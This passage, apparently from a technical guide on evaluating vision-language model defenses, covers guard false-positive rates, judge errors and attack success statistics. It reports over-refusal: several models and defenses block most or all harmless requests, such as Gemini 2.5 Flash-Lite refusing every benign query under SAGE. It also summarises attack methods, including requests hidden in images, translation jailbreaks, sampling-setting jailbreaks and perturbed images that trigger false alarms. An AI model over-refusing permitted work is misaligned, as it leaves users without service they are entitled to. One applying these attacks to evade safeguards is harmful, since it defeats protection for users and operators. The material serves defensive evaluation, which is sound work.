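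The comparison should also include differentially private training, which limits each record's influence and adds noise. Aerni and colleagues used so little noise that the mathematical privacy guarantee became meaningless. Even so, the attack found at least 5.5 times as many canaries in similarly accurate models with other defenses as in the differentially private model. These tests all used small image classifiers, so the figures may not apply to VLMs, but the flaws in the standard tests would still apply.

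### Pixel robustness and privacy

A robustness test alters the image given to a fixed model, whereas a membership test estimates how the model would differ if its training data had not included a particular image. A good result on one is therefore not evidence of a good result on the other. For example, a model could memorize a client's invoice and reproduce its text for every slightly altered copy, making it robust to small pixel changes but a serious privacy risk.

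Adversarial training can increase leakage. It teaches a model to give the right answer for slightly altered copies of each training image, which can give that image more influence on the model. In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019), Liwei Song, Reza Shokri and Prateek Mittal found that such defenses increased the attacker's advantage against image classifiers by up to 4.5 times. Advantage is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, an average measure with the same weakness as accuracy.

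That is enough reason to test a hardened VLM for privacy separately. A developer who replaces CLIP with an encoder like FARE should compare the two encoders on images used for hardening and on similar held-out images. If the developer hardened the encoder on clients' invoices, the test should use those invoices, with canaries planted among them before training.

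## Clean utility and the cost of false alarms

A low attack success rate means little unless the tester also shows how the defense affects legitimate users. A guard model that blocked every image would keep the attack success rate at zero, and a privacy defense that never replied would leak nothing, but neither would let a user do something as ordinary as having an invoice read.

Some models flag almost everything as unsafe. *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models to label requests as safe or unsafe. One of them, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, flagged 93% of the harmful requests in a set of image jailbreaks and 93% of ordinary questions about pictures, so it distinguished the two no better than random guessing would.

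### Measuring what users lose

Clean utility is task performance on unattacked inputs with all defenses switched on. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless inputs that a detector flags or blocks. The benign refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the system refuses, whichever component causes the refusal.

Suppose the invoice reader gets 940 of 1,000 harmless invoices right with its defenses off. With a guard model added, the guard blocks 20 invoices, the reader refuses another 10, and it reads 912 correctly. The guard's FPR is 2%, the benign refusal rate, which counts both blocks and refusals, is 3%, and clean utility is 91.2%, a loss of 2.8 percentage points. A tester who left out the 30 blocked or refused invoices would get 912 out of 970, or 94%, and conclude that the guard does not reduce clean utility.

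A defense can also lower clean utility without refusing anything, as robust encoders do when they blur small print.

Delay and computation matter too. In *CrossGuard*, Zhang, Li and Lu (2025) timed their guard model and two others on the same type of GPU. CrossGuard took 0.24 seconds per input, Llama Guard 3 Vision 0.63 seconds and LlavaGuard 33 seconds. A firm that processes invoices overnight might accept 33 seconds per invoice, but an employee waiting at a screen would not. The tester should time the whole system and report the average response time and the times for the slowest few percent of requests.

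A defense that refuses too much can look inexpensive when measured by cost per request, because refusals are short. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) compared the price of running five commercial models with and without two defenses. ECSO, which has the model check its own answer and sometimes write a new one, raised the average price by a factor of 1.1 to 2.8. SAGE, which wraps each request in safety instructions, lowered the price on four of the five models, mainly by shortening the replies. These averages include harmful requests, which a defense should refuse, but SAGE also refused many harmless ones. Dividing the total cost of harmless requests by the number completed would remove the advantage a defense gains by refusing them.

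### Comparing detectors at one false-positive rate

Most detectors give each input a score and block it if the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks and blocks more harmless inputs. Plotting the detection rate against the FPR for every threshold gives the detector's threshold curve. Here are three points from the curves of two imaginary detectors:

| FPR | Attacks caught by detector A | Attacks caught by detector B |
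|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 96% |
| 1% | 80% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 40% | 85% |

Comparing two detectors' detection rates is fair only if the tester first sets both detectors to the same false positive rate (FPR). If detector A's developer sets the threshold for an FPR of 10% and advertises a 99% detection rate, while detector B's developer sets it for 0.1% and advertises 85%, A looks better, even though a firm that can't tolerate an FPR above 1% should choose B.

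In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared two of Anthropic's guard designs at the same refusal rate. They set the thresholds so that each system would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and then paid people to attack both. The attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries against the older design and 2 in 226,000 against the newer one. The rate per query fell by about half without the newer design blocking more of WildChat. However, two weaknesses are too few to show the size of the improvement, and the two systems protected different Claude models.

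A guard that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe" gives a single point instead of a curve. If the tester can see token probabilities, they can use the probability of "unsafe" as the score. The tester should choose the threshold on one set of harmless inputs and report the FPR on another, because the FPR on the first set will usually be slightly too low.

### When attacks are rare

Even with an FPR of 1%, most of a detector's blocks can be false alarms, because harmless requests usually far outnumber attacks. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector catches 95% of attacks with an FPR of 1%. The detector stops 95 attacks but also blocks 1% of the 999,900 harmless requests, or 9,999. Only 95 of its 10,094 blocks (0.9%) are correct.

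In general, if a share π of requests are attacks, the detection rate is d, and the FPR is f, then the share of blocked requests that are attacks is πd / (πd + (1 − π)f). The table uses the same million requests and 95% detection rate.

| FPR | Attacks caught | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.05% | 95 | 500 | 16% |
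| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

Catching more attacks would hardly reduce the share of blocks that are false alarms. Even if a detector caught all 100 attacks, at a false positive rate of 1%, 99% of the inputs it blocked would still be benign.

Benchmarks can hide this problem because attacks make up so much of their data. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests text guards on a set in which 57% of the prompts are unsafe, and summarizes each guard with an F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe content caught with the share of flags that are correct. A detector with 95% detection and a 1% FPR would have an F1 score of 97% on that mix of prompts, but 2% on the million requests above.

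The harm from a false alarm depends on what the system does after a flag. If every flag suspended an account, about 99 of every 100 suspended users would be innocent at an FPR of 1%. If a flag only sent the request to a slower, more accurate check, most of those users would notice a short delay at worst.

### What one production system costs

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers now include such a second check. They are guard models trained on synthetic examples based on written rules about what is allowed, and they mainly aim to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 more refusals, and increased computation by 23.7%.

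In the newer system, a small probe screens all traffic by reading activations the model already produces. Only suspicious exchanges go on to a stronger classifier, so the probe can raise many false alarms without itself causing refusals. Cunningham and colleagues report that, in an earlier version with two separate classifiers, the first used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. Together they therefore used about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much compute as running the second classifier on everything.

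Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of use on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. It would increase computation by about 1% on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. Human attackers spent over 1,700 hours on 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness.

The paper also describes a 40-fold cut in computation, but this is relative to an intermediate design that used 50% more than the previous generation. If the previous generation added 23.7%, the intermediate design would have added about 36%, and a fortieth of that is 0.9%. The published figures are therefore consistent, but the reduction relative to the system in the 2025 paper is closer to 25-fold.

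The 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment, in which the classifiers score real traffic without blocking it. This is a good way to measure an FPR because it uses the requests users actually send. If some of the flagged requests were real attacks, the FPR is lower than 0.05%. But the figure doesn't include requests that Claude may refuse without the classifiers. Detecting content about weapons of mass destruction is also easier than telling a forged invoice from a real one, so a firm shouldn't expect 0.05% from a general-purpose guard.

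### Three sets of harmless inputs

The FPR depends heavily on which harmless inputs the tester chooses. An evaluation of a VLM needs at least three sets:

- ordinary traffic, sampled in its natural proportions, to estimate what users will experience;
- harmless inputs that look dangerous, such as an accountant's question about how forgers alter invoices;
- corrupted or text-heavy images, such as blurred receipts, forms, and manuals full of commands.

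Zhang, Guan and colleagues show how much the rates can differ. They sent three guards 100 typed requests of each kind below and counted how many each guard blocked.

| Guard | Harmful | Harmless but dangerous-looking | Ordinary harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 100 | 78 | 13 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 81 | 10 | 1 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 99 | 76 | 14 |

Pooling equal numbers from the two harmless sets would give WildGuard an FPR of 45.5%. With nine ordinary requests for every dangerous-looking one, the pooled rate would be 19.5%. Neither mix represents a real group of users, and a tester could get almost any result between 13% and 78% by changing the mix. Even the 13% rate on ordinary requests isn't a production rate, because both harmless sets come from a benchmark designed to study over-refusal.

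Corrupted and text-heavy images need their own false-alarm rate because a guard may block a harmless invoice for being blurry or containing a printed command. Comparing matched copies, as in the injection tests, shows which of these caused the block. The test sets also have to reflect the product's ordinary traffic, which includes text-heavy images for a firm that processes invoices.

### Guards that react to the wording

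Omni-UBench tests how often guards raise false alarms and why. It has 183,977 samples of text, images, audio and video from 37 sources, and about 22% of them are harmless. One part pairs harmless pictures with wording that is common in jailbreaks, such as a request for steps to perform the activity shown. Another part replaces harmful content with a placeholder, such as a blank picture. A guard that understood the request would flag neither. The table shows the percentage of each kind of input that six models flagged.

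| Model | Ordinary picture questions | Image jailbreaks (MM-SafetyBench) | Harmless pictures with jailbreak wording | Blanked-out pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 93 | 93 | 79 | 99 |
| MultiGuard | 0 | 100 | 84 | 79 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni-7B | 21 | 93 | 74 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 85 | 37 | 0 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 1 | 70 | 25 | 0 |
| OmniGuard-7B | 3 | 35 | 3 | 0 |

The last two columns suggest that MultiGuard mostly recognizes how jailbreaks are worded, despite its perfect scores in the first two. It flags jailbreak wording beside a harmless picture 84% of the time, compared with an average of 46% across all 15 models. MultiGuard's false-alarm rate is only 16 points below its detection rate, whereas the gap for Gemini 2.5 Flash is 48 points. The comparison is rough because some of the wording comes from other jailbreak collections.

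Training a model as a guard can increase false alarms. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-Omni-30B and MiniCPM-o-4.5 on part of their data. The models' scores for catching jailbreaks rose by 21 and 48 points respectively, but their average scores on the two false-alarm tests fell by 12 and 31 points.

The benchmark combines safety, utility and reliability into one score by taking their geometric mean, so a model that blocks everything can't do well. However, the combined score hides differences that a buyer would care about. OmniGuard-7B and Gemini 2.5 Flash have similar combined scores, 86.0 and 87.6, but their safety scores are 67 and 89. OmniGuard's few false alarms offset the attacks it misses. Firms would weigh those two kinds of error differently depending on whether they fear fraud or delays more.

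Zhang, Li and Lu plot each guard's security against its utility. Security is the share of MM-SafetyBench attacks the guard stops, and utility is the share of harmless questions it lets through from MMBench, a general picture-question benchmark. JailDAM and HiddenDetect stopped most attacks but blocked far too many harmless questions. LlavaGuard and Llama Guard 3 Vision blocked few harmless questions but missed too many attacks. CrossGuard did well on both measures, and its average attack success rate over five attack sets was 2.8%, compared with 30% to 78% for the other four guards.

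The plot shows each guard at only one threshold, so JailDAM or HiddenDetect might have done better at another. The choice of harmless questions also favors CrossGuard. Its 1,616 training examples include harmful instructions written in images, but its harmless examples come from VQAv2, mostly questions about everyday photos. CrossGuard could therefore have learned to treat a picture full of text as suspicious. MMBench's general questions are a weak test for that, so the firm would need to run CrossGuard on real invoices.

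### Attackers who force false alarms

An ordinary FPR is measured on the assumption that nobody is trying to raise it. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) altered harmless photographs so that guard models would flag them. In their scenario, the attacker posts the pictures online, other people use them in normal requests, and the guard blocks those requests. In NIST's terms, this is an attack on availability, because the service stops working for its users even though nobody obtains harmful content.

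The attack uses projected gradient descent to make the guard more likely to output "unsafe" and to move the vision encoder's output for the picture closer to its outputs for a varied collection of unsafe pictures. The second objective helps because the attacker doesn't know what users will ask about the picture. The attack succeeded about 38% of the time with one unsafe reference picture and 85% of the time with 100.

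On four open guards, the altered pictures caused false alarms 70% to 81% of the time at ε = 8/255 and 76% to 86% of the time at 16/255, with requests that the search had not used. JPEG compression lowered one success rate only from 78% to 71%, and smoothing lowered it to 61%. The attacker could also choose which violation the guard reported. On Llama Guard 3 Vision, about 80% of attempts to make the guard label a harmless picture as a violent crime or a sex-related crime succeeded. Such a label could be serious for a user whose service suspends accounts automatically.

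A small number of pictures altered to trigger a guard could cause more false alarms than all its ordinary errors. Suppose a guard has a false positive rate of 0.1%, and 1% of harmless requests contain an altered picture that triggers it 80% of the time. The guard then blocks about 0.9% of harmless requests, nine times as many as it would without the altered pictures.

The attack needs the guard's weights, and pictures built for one guard fooled the others only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time. These low rates give little assurance that closed guards would resist attack, because Shi and colleagues built each picture on a single guard. They consider low transfer an advantage, since a competitor attacking a rival's service wouldn't want to disrupt its own. An attacker who wanted transfer could build each picture on several encoders at once, as Hu and colleagues did in their attack on GPT-4o.

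The paper reports false-positive rates of 0% to 0.4% on unaltered pictures, but the team first removed pictures that Llama Guard 3 Vision flagged and replaced prompts that caused false alarms. This filtering isolates the effect of the attack, but it also discards the errors that an ordinary false-positive rate should count, so the low rates don't show that guards rarely make mistakes. A complete evaluation needs two false-positive rates, one on unfiltered harmless inputs and one on harmless inputs that an attacker has altered within a stated budget.

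### Counting the guard's share

When a system refuses a harmful request, the refusal may come from the guard or the model. Papers usually add the two together and credit the guard with the total. Zhang, Guan and colleagues separate them without running new queries. When the guard blocks a request, the software returns a fixed message and never calls the model. A tester can therefore count the guard's blocks by searching for that exact message, then use a judge to count refusals among the remaining replies. The guard's share is its blocks divided by the sum of the two counts.

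They tested WildGuard, which reads only text, in front of two open models, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B. Each cell used 100 harmful requests.

| What the guard read | Guard blocks | Model refusals | Guard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | All | 0% |
| The request disguised as code or formal logic | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

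A results table could describe all three settings as "WildGuard enabled". In the first, the attacker controlled what the guard saw by moving the request into an image. In the third, the tester gave the guard information that no deployed guard would have.

The guard's share of refusals doesn't measure how much harm it prevented. Against requests disguised as code, WildGuard blocked 28 of 100 before they reached InternVL3, but the attack success rate fell only from 57% to 48%. Most of the blocked requests would probably have failed anyway. To measure the guard's benefit, the tester has to run the same requests with the guard off.

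### Text guards that never see the image

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues sent each plainly worded harmful request twice, once as typed text and once as text in an image with a typed line telling the model to answer the question shown. These are the results for Pixtral-12B, in percent.

| Guard | Typed: blocked | Typed: attack success | Image: blocked | Image: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
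| None | – | 45 | – | 60 |
| WildGuard (reads text) | 100 | 0 | 0 | 59 |
| Llama Guard 3 (reads text) | 81 | 9 | 0 | 61 |
| GuardReasoner-VL (reads text and images) | 99 | 1 | 98 | 2 |

A test on InternVL3 alone could have missed the problem because that model refuses most of these requests itself. When the requests were in images, the system refused all 100 with GuardReasoner-VL and 91 with a text guard. GuardReasoner-VL blocked 99 of them before they reached the model, but the text guard blocked none, so all 91 refusals came from InternVL3. If the firm used the text guard and later replaced InternVL3 with Pixtral, it would have no protection against requests in images.

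The text guards blocked no harmful requests in images because the test software never passed them the images. These guards accept only text. To check whether they were bad at judging images, the team repeated the experiment with harmless requests. WildGuard had blocked 78 dangerous-looking requests and 13 ordinary ones when they were typed, but neither it nor Llama Guard 3 blocked any in images. An inaccurate detector would still have responded to some inputs, but these guards gave the same verdict on all 300 images, harmful or harmless.

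The fault therefore lies in how the system connects its parts. Extracting the text from each image and sending it to the guard might fix it, but the study didn't test this. Using GuardReasoner-VL closes the gap, but it also blocks many harmless requests. When requests were in images, it blocked 81 of 100 harmless requests that looked dangerous and 11 of 100 ordinary ones, about the same as when they were typed.

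### What a defense may read during a test

The 99% share in the earlier table came from giving the guard the plain request instead of the disguised version. Testers can make this mistake without noticing because a test record often contains both versions, the plain one for the judge and the disguised one for the model, and software with only one prompt field can't store them separately.

ECSO shows how much the choice can matter. When a request includes an image, ECSO has the model check whether its first answer was harmful. If the model flags the answer, ECSO has it describe the image and then answer again using the description in place of the image. The prompt for each step includes the user's request. Zhang and colleagues activated ECSO by attaching an unrelated image to disguised requests, then compared the attack success rate with the rate for the same requests without an image.

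On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with requests disguised as code, ECSO reduced attack success by 63 points when its checks could read the plain request. When they could read only what the attacker had sent, the reduction was 3 points, which was not statistically significant. These two results came from different days. When the team ran both versions in one session, the reduction without the plain request was 11 points, still not significant, so access to the plain request greatly inflated ECSO's measured benefit either way. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, the benefit was about the same in both versions.

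The effect of the plain request depended on where the defense used it. On the two open models, it lowered attack success by 24 to 47 points for the guard and by 12 to 36 points for ECSO. It made no significant difference to SemanticSmooth, which answers several paraphrases of the attack and picks one answer by vote, because SemanticSmooth used the plain request only in the vote.

Zhang and colleagues expected the plain request to help ECSO mainly by improving its harm check. Giving it to that step alone made no significant difference, but giving it only to the step that writes the final answer restored much of the effect in the two cases where the full effect was largest. The improvement came from the model answering a plain harmful question, which is much easier to refuse than a disguised one, rather than from the defense recognizing the attack better.

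The team also examined the code of four other test systems and a benchmark. Some stored the plain and disguised versions side by side, but the team found no published result that this had inflated. So far, they have demonstrated the risk only in their own experiments. A tester can rule it out by saving the exact text and pixels that each part of the defense received and checking that the attacker could have sent them.

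### Near-zero attack success, near-total refusal

SAGE's results show why every safety score has to appear next to results on harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues combined SAGE with an unrelated image of a typed caption about a mountain landscape. They measured the benign refusal rate on 100 harmless requests from JailbreakBench, which match harmful requests by topic. The first four columns of figures give that rate, and the last gives the attack success rate for two kinds of disguised request, all as percentages.

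| Model | No defense | SAGE | Image only | SAGE and image | Attack success with SAGE and image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20 | 71 | 79 | 93 | 0–1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12 | 47 | 21 | 74 | 2–8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11 | 91 | 78 | 100 | 0–1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 4 | 59 | 20 | 88 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 14 | 63 | 23 | 0–3 |

With SAGE and the image, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite stopped at least 99% of the attacks but also refused every harmless request. The three Gemini models refused between 74% and 100% of the harmless requests. These requests look more dangerous than ordinary traffic, so everyday refusal rates would probably be lower. They were also plainly worded, unlike the attacks, so the results don't show how often the models would refuse harmless code or logic problems.

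The image itself caused many of the false refusals. Without any defense, attaching it raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate on benign requests from 3% to 63%. Adding SAGE lowered that rate to 23%, but raised it on the other four models. An invoice reader receives an image with every request, so the firm has to measure refusals with images attached, on the model it plans to use.

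## Scoring attacks and comparing success rates

A firm choosing between two invoice readers will probably buy the second if an attack succeeds on 30% of goals against the first and 20% against the second. Both rates come from past tests, but the firm cares about attacks it hasn't seen yet. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) treats an attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as the survival rate in a drug trial estimates how future patients will fare.

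### What an ASR estimates

Four choices define that probability:

- The success criteria specify which replies or actions count as a success. The judge only approximates them.
- The goal distribution is the population from which the tester draws the attack goals, such as all the frauds a supplier might attempt.
- The conditions cover the attacker's access and budgets.
- The combination rule turns several attempts at one goal into a single result. It may count only the first attempt, for example, or require at least one success.

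Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for comparing ASRs. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing. A drug trial that compared two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another would fail this requirement, however many patients it had. The second, measurement validity, is that each reported ASR is a good estimate of its own underlying probability. A confidence interval doesn't ensure that either requirement is met, because it accounts only for sampling error.

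Researchers found that a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues compared success rates that measured different things. The paper's jailbreak varies the settings that control randomness in a model's replies. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the paper reported 89% success for this method and 31% for the gradient attack GCG. But the first method collected eight replies at each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while GCG ran for 500 steps and then got one reply. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the gap doesn't show which attack is better. A fairer test would have given GCG 392 replies too, using suffixes from different steps of its search.

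To separate the effect of the settings from that of the extra attempts, Chouldechova and colleagues collected 49 replies to each of 100 harmful requests at each of the 49 settings. On the 13B model, the success rate of a single reply stayed near 20% at almost every setting, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies rose with temperature, the main control on randomness. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed, but gave others that had almost never worked a small chance of success on each attempt, so repeated attempts were more likely to produce at least one success. On the smaller 7B model, the single-reply rate also rose with temperature.

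The attack goals can also be flawed. One widely cited comparison of jailbreaks included ten requests that supposedly broke OpenAI's rules on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one of them would clearly break the rules, answering seven might, and answering two would not. Several of the requests asked only whether the model could do something. A test of whether a model helps with forgery would have the same flaw if it counted an answer to "Can you edit invoices?" as a successful attack.

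### Who decides that an attack worked

When the result of an attack is free text, testers judge it by string matching, with a model or with human reviewers.

String matching looks for refusal phrases and counts every reply without one as a success. It is inexpensive and repeatable, but a reply that doesn't refuse may still be unhelpful. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The attack succeeded 96.0% of the time according to string matching, and 2.7% according to a model that graded replies against written criteria. Vicuna had only translated the request back into English in 31 of 50 of its replies that they reviewed.

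Model judges also differ from each other. In the same study, a fictional-story attack never succeeded according to a fine-tuned classifier but succeeded 37.3% of the time according to the model with written criteria. The classifier gave the translation attack a much higher success rate than that model did, so neither judge is consistently stricter.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges on the same human-labeled replies. The best, JADES, breaks each request into smaller questions and scores the answers separately. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of one set and 95.2% of another. JailbreakBench's judge, which gives a single overall verdict, agreed on 85.5% of the second set. That is only modestly better than the 78% a judge would have scored by always answering "failed", since only 73 of the set's 330 replies were successes.

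Mu's figures imply that JailbreakBench's judge flagged 85 replies as successful attacks, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 real successes. Its labels would give an ASR of 26% instead of 22%. The difference is only four points because the two kinds of error partly cancel, and they may not cancel on another model.

Human reviewers are the usual standard, but they need safeguards too. For *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two people labeled 150 replies to picture-based requests without knowing which system wrote each reply, what the guard did or what verdict the automated judge gave. Evaluators should also fix the success criteria before labeling starts. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) discloses that one line of its labeling guide was added after the first audit, so readers can take that into account.

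When an attack uses an image, it may fail only because the model misread the image. *MMJailBench* (2026) therefore also reports a conditional attack success rate (ASR), which excludes replies that don't match the instruction. If 20 of 100 attacks succeed and the model misunderstands 50 of the others, the ordinary ASR is 20% and the conditional ASR is 40%.

### How judge errors change the rate

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. Its sensitivity is the share of real successes that it recognizes, and its false-success rate is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes. The expected result is

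reported ASR = sensitivity × true ASR + false-success rate × (1 − true ASR)

Suppose the true ASR is 5%, the judge's sensitivity is 90% and its false-success rate is 5%. The reported ASR is then 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0925, or 9.25%. With one attempt at each of 2,000 goals, the judge correctly labels 90 of the 100 real successes but also counts 95 of the 1,900 failures as successes. It labels about 95% of all attempts correctly, yet more than half of the successes it reports are false.

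Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, reverse the calculation with a formula that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

corrected ASR = (reported ASR − false-success rate) / (sensitivity − false-success rate)

In this example, the correction gives (0.0925 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.05, the true rate. The tester estimates the judge's two error rates from a hand-labeled sample of replies, so the correction adds uncertainty. If the sample contains 100 successful replies and 200 failed ones, and the judge makes errors at exactly the rates above, Lee and colleagues' 95% confidence interval for the true ASR runs from 0.6% to 8.4%.

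About five sixths of that uncertainty comes from the 200 failed replies, because at a low ASR nearly every reply is a failure that the judge could mistake for a success. Using 1,000 failed replies in the sample narrows the interval to 2.9–7.2%. When successes are rare, it may be easier to have people check all 185 flagged replies to remove the false successes, and check a random sample of the rest to estimate how many successes the judge missed.

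The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the test as on the labeled sample. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each have a true ASR of 50%, scored by a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The judge's sensitivity and false-success rate are 90% and 30% on the first system but 76% and 16% on the second, so the measured ASRs are 60% and 46%.

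Real comparisons can go wrong in the same way. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak that a rule-based judge scored as succeeding on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a ChatGPT judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, so the choice of judge changed which model appeared safer. *MultiBreak* (2026) found that, for each of two models, the ASRs from two newer judges differed by about 30%.

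Using one labeled sample to correct both systems' scores can make the comparison worse. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on exam questions marked by AI judges. On biology, the judges separated right from wrong answers much better for one model than for the other. A correction that assumed equal error rates ranked the less accurate model higher, with high confidence. These were ordinary questions, but attacks and defenses change a model's writing style at least as much as switching models does, so each system needs its own labeled replies.

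### Judges on multimodal and attacked replies

Most evidence on automated judges comes from text. Tan, Hu and Lee (2026), in *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, provide one of the larger tests of these judges on image attacks. They placed harmful and harmless requests in short comics and had people label 2,869 replies from 20 models. On the harmful requests, a majority vote of automated judges missed 18.3% of harmful replies and wrongly flagged 10.0% of harmless ones.

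The judges did much worse on harmless requests about sensitive subjects, missing 42.2% of harmful replies and wrongly flagging 23.4% of the rest. They flagged 352 of 1,435 replies, while people considered only 45 harmful. The error rates imply that only about 26 of the 352 flags were correct. A tester who measured the judges' errors only on harmful requests would therefore badly underestimate how often they wrongly flag replies to harmless ones.

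*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges did worse on replies from attacked text models. People labeled 6,642 replies that one judge, StrongREJECT, had counted as successes, and found only 1,437 (22%) harmful. (The paper attaches its percentages to the wrong counts.) On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other judges did little better than chance on average.

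This result shows that a flag can be weak evidence of harm. Adding more judges didn't reliably help, because on some kinds of request nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict. But the result doesn't show that judges are useless on attacked replies in general. The sample left out every reply that StrongREJECT had rated safe, including the plain refusals that any judge should recognize, so StrongREJECT had already misclassified every harmless reply in it.

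### Picking the winner with the judge that scores it

The more attempts an attack gets, the more likely the judge is to wrongly mark at least one reply as a success, and picking the best of many replies favors these errors. If the judge has a false-success rate of 5% and each goal gets ten independent attempts, a perfectly safe model would get an ASR of about 40%.

A second judge can check the reply the first one picked. If it errs as often as the first judge but independently, the false ASR falls from 40% to 2%, but if both judges make the same mistakes, it stays at 40%. In Chouldechova and colleagues' experiment, using a separate model to pick the replies lowered the ASR only modestly. However, the two models had the same kind of training on similar data, so they may have shared many errors. Having humans review the selected replies is a stronger check.

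*A Coin Flip for Safety* shows that correcting for wrongly flagged replies can change how attacks rank. In one comparison, Best-of-N, which makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts per request, had the highest ASR of all the attacks before correction and the lowest after the team multiplied each ASR by the share of flagged replies that people confirmed. The team recommends collecting several flagged replies per goal instead of stopping at the first, since a single flag may well be an error.

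### How much could be chance

Even with a perfect judge, the measured ASR can differ from the true rate by chance. If the true ASR is 3%, the chance of seeing no successes in 100 independent trials is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%. Zero successes in 100 trials are therefore consistent with a true rate of about 3%. In general, zero successes in n trials give a 95% upper confidence limit of roughly 3/n, so supporting a claim of "below 1%" takes about 300 trials without a success.

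The same calculation applies to checks on judges. *Scenes as an Attack Surface* (2026) compared a judge's verdicts with human labels on 50 replies and found 94% agreement. People labeled 39 replies as successes and the judge labeled 36, so all three disagreements were successes that the judge missed. The judge did not label any failed reply as a success, but the sample had only 11 failed replies, so its false-success rate could still be as high as 24%.

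When there are some successes, a simple 95% interval starts by adding two successes and two failures to the data. With x successes in n trials, the adjusted rate is p = (x + 2)/(n + 4), and the interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/(n + 4))

If 10 of 100 attacks succeed, the 95% plus-four confidence interval for the attack success rate is 5.4% to 17.7%. Another system with 15 successful attacks out of 100 could easily be just as safe.

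Testing both systems on the same goals gives a more precise comparison. Suppose we run an attack on two invoice readers with the same 200 goals, and it succeeds on 40 with reader A and 28 with reader B.

| | B resists | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A resists | 152 | 8 |
| A fails | 20 | 20 |

McNemar's test uses only the 28 goals on which the readers differ. If the readers were equally vulnerable, the attack on each of those goals would be as likely to have succeeded against A as against B, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8 would be 3.6%. An unpaired test would put the chance of so large a difference at 11%, because it would count the varying difficulty of the goals as noise. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defenses, states that its test is unpaired, which at least allows the result to be interpreted correctly.

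The report should also give the size of the difference. Here A's ASR is six points higher, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 11 points. A is therefore probably worse, but perhaps not by enough to matter.

### Counting goals, not attempts

Standard confidence intervals for a success rate assume independent trials, but repeated attempts at the same goal aren't independent. Suppose a tester makes 20 attempts at each of 50 goals. Every attempt succeeds for 10 of the goals and fails for the other 40, so the success rate is 20%. Treating the attempts as 1,000 independent trials gives a 95% interval of about 17.5% to 22.5%. But the test contains only 50 separate goals, and using 50 as the sample size gives an interval of about 9% to 31%.

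Bootstrap resampling handles this without a special formula. The tester draws 50 goals at random from the original 50, allowing repeats, keeps all the attempts for each, and recalculates the ASR. After doing this a few thousand times, the tester reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results. To compare two systems, the tester draws the same goals for both, which preserves the pairing. If several goals share a photograph, the tester should draw them together.

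Random seeds, the numbers that start a program's random choices, can cause a similar mistake. Ehghaghi and colleagues used the same 200 goals for all ten seeds and report an ASR of 54%, plus or minus 1 point, for GCG on the fully trained Tulu3 model. Their methods include resampling by goal, but an interval that narrow can cover only the variation between runs on those 200 goals. For new goals of the same kind, the uncertainty could be as large as 7 points.

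### The run record

Repeating or reinterpreting an ASR requires knowing how the tester produced it, so the record for each run should include at least the following:

| What to record | Details |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, provider and date, since providers can change a hosted model without notice |
| Instructions and safeguards | Full system prompt, tools, guard models and their thresholds |
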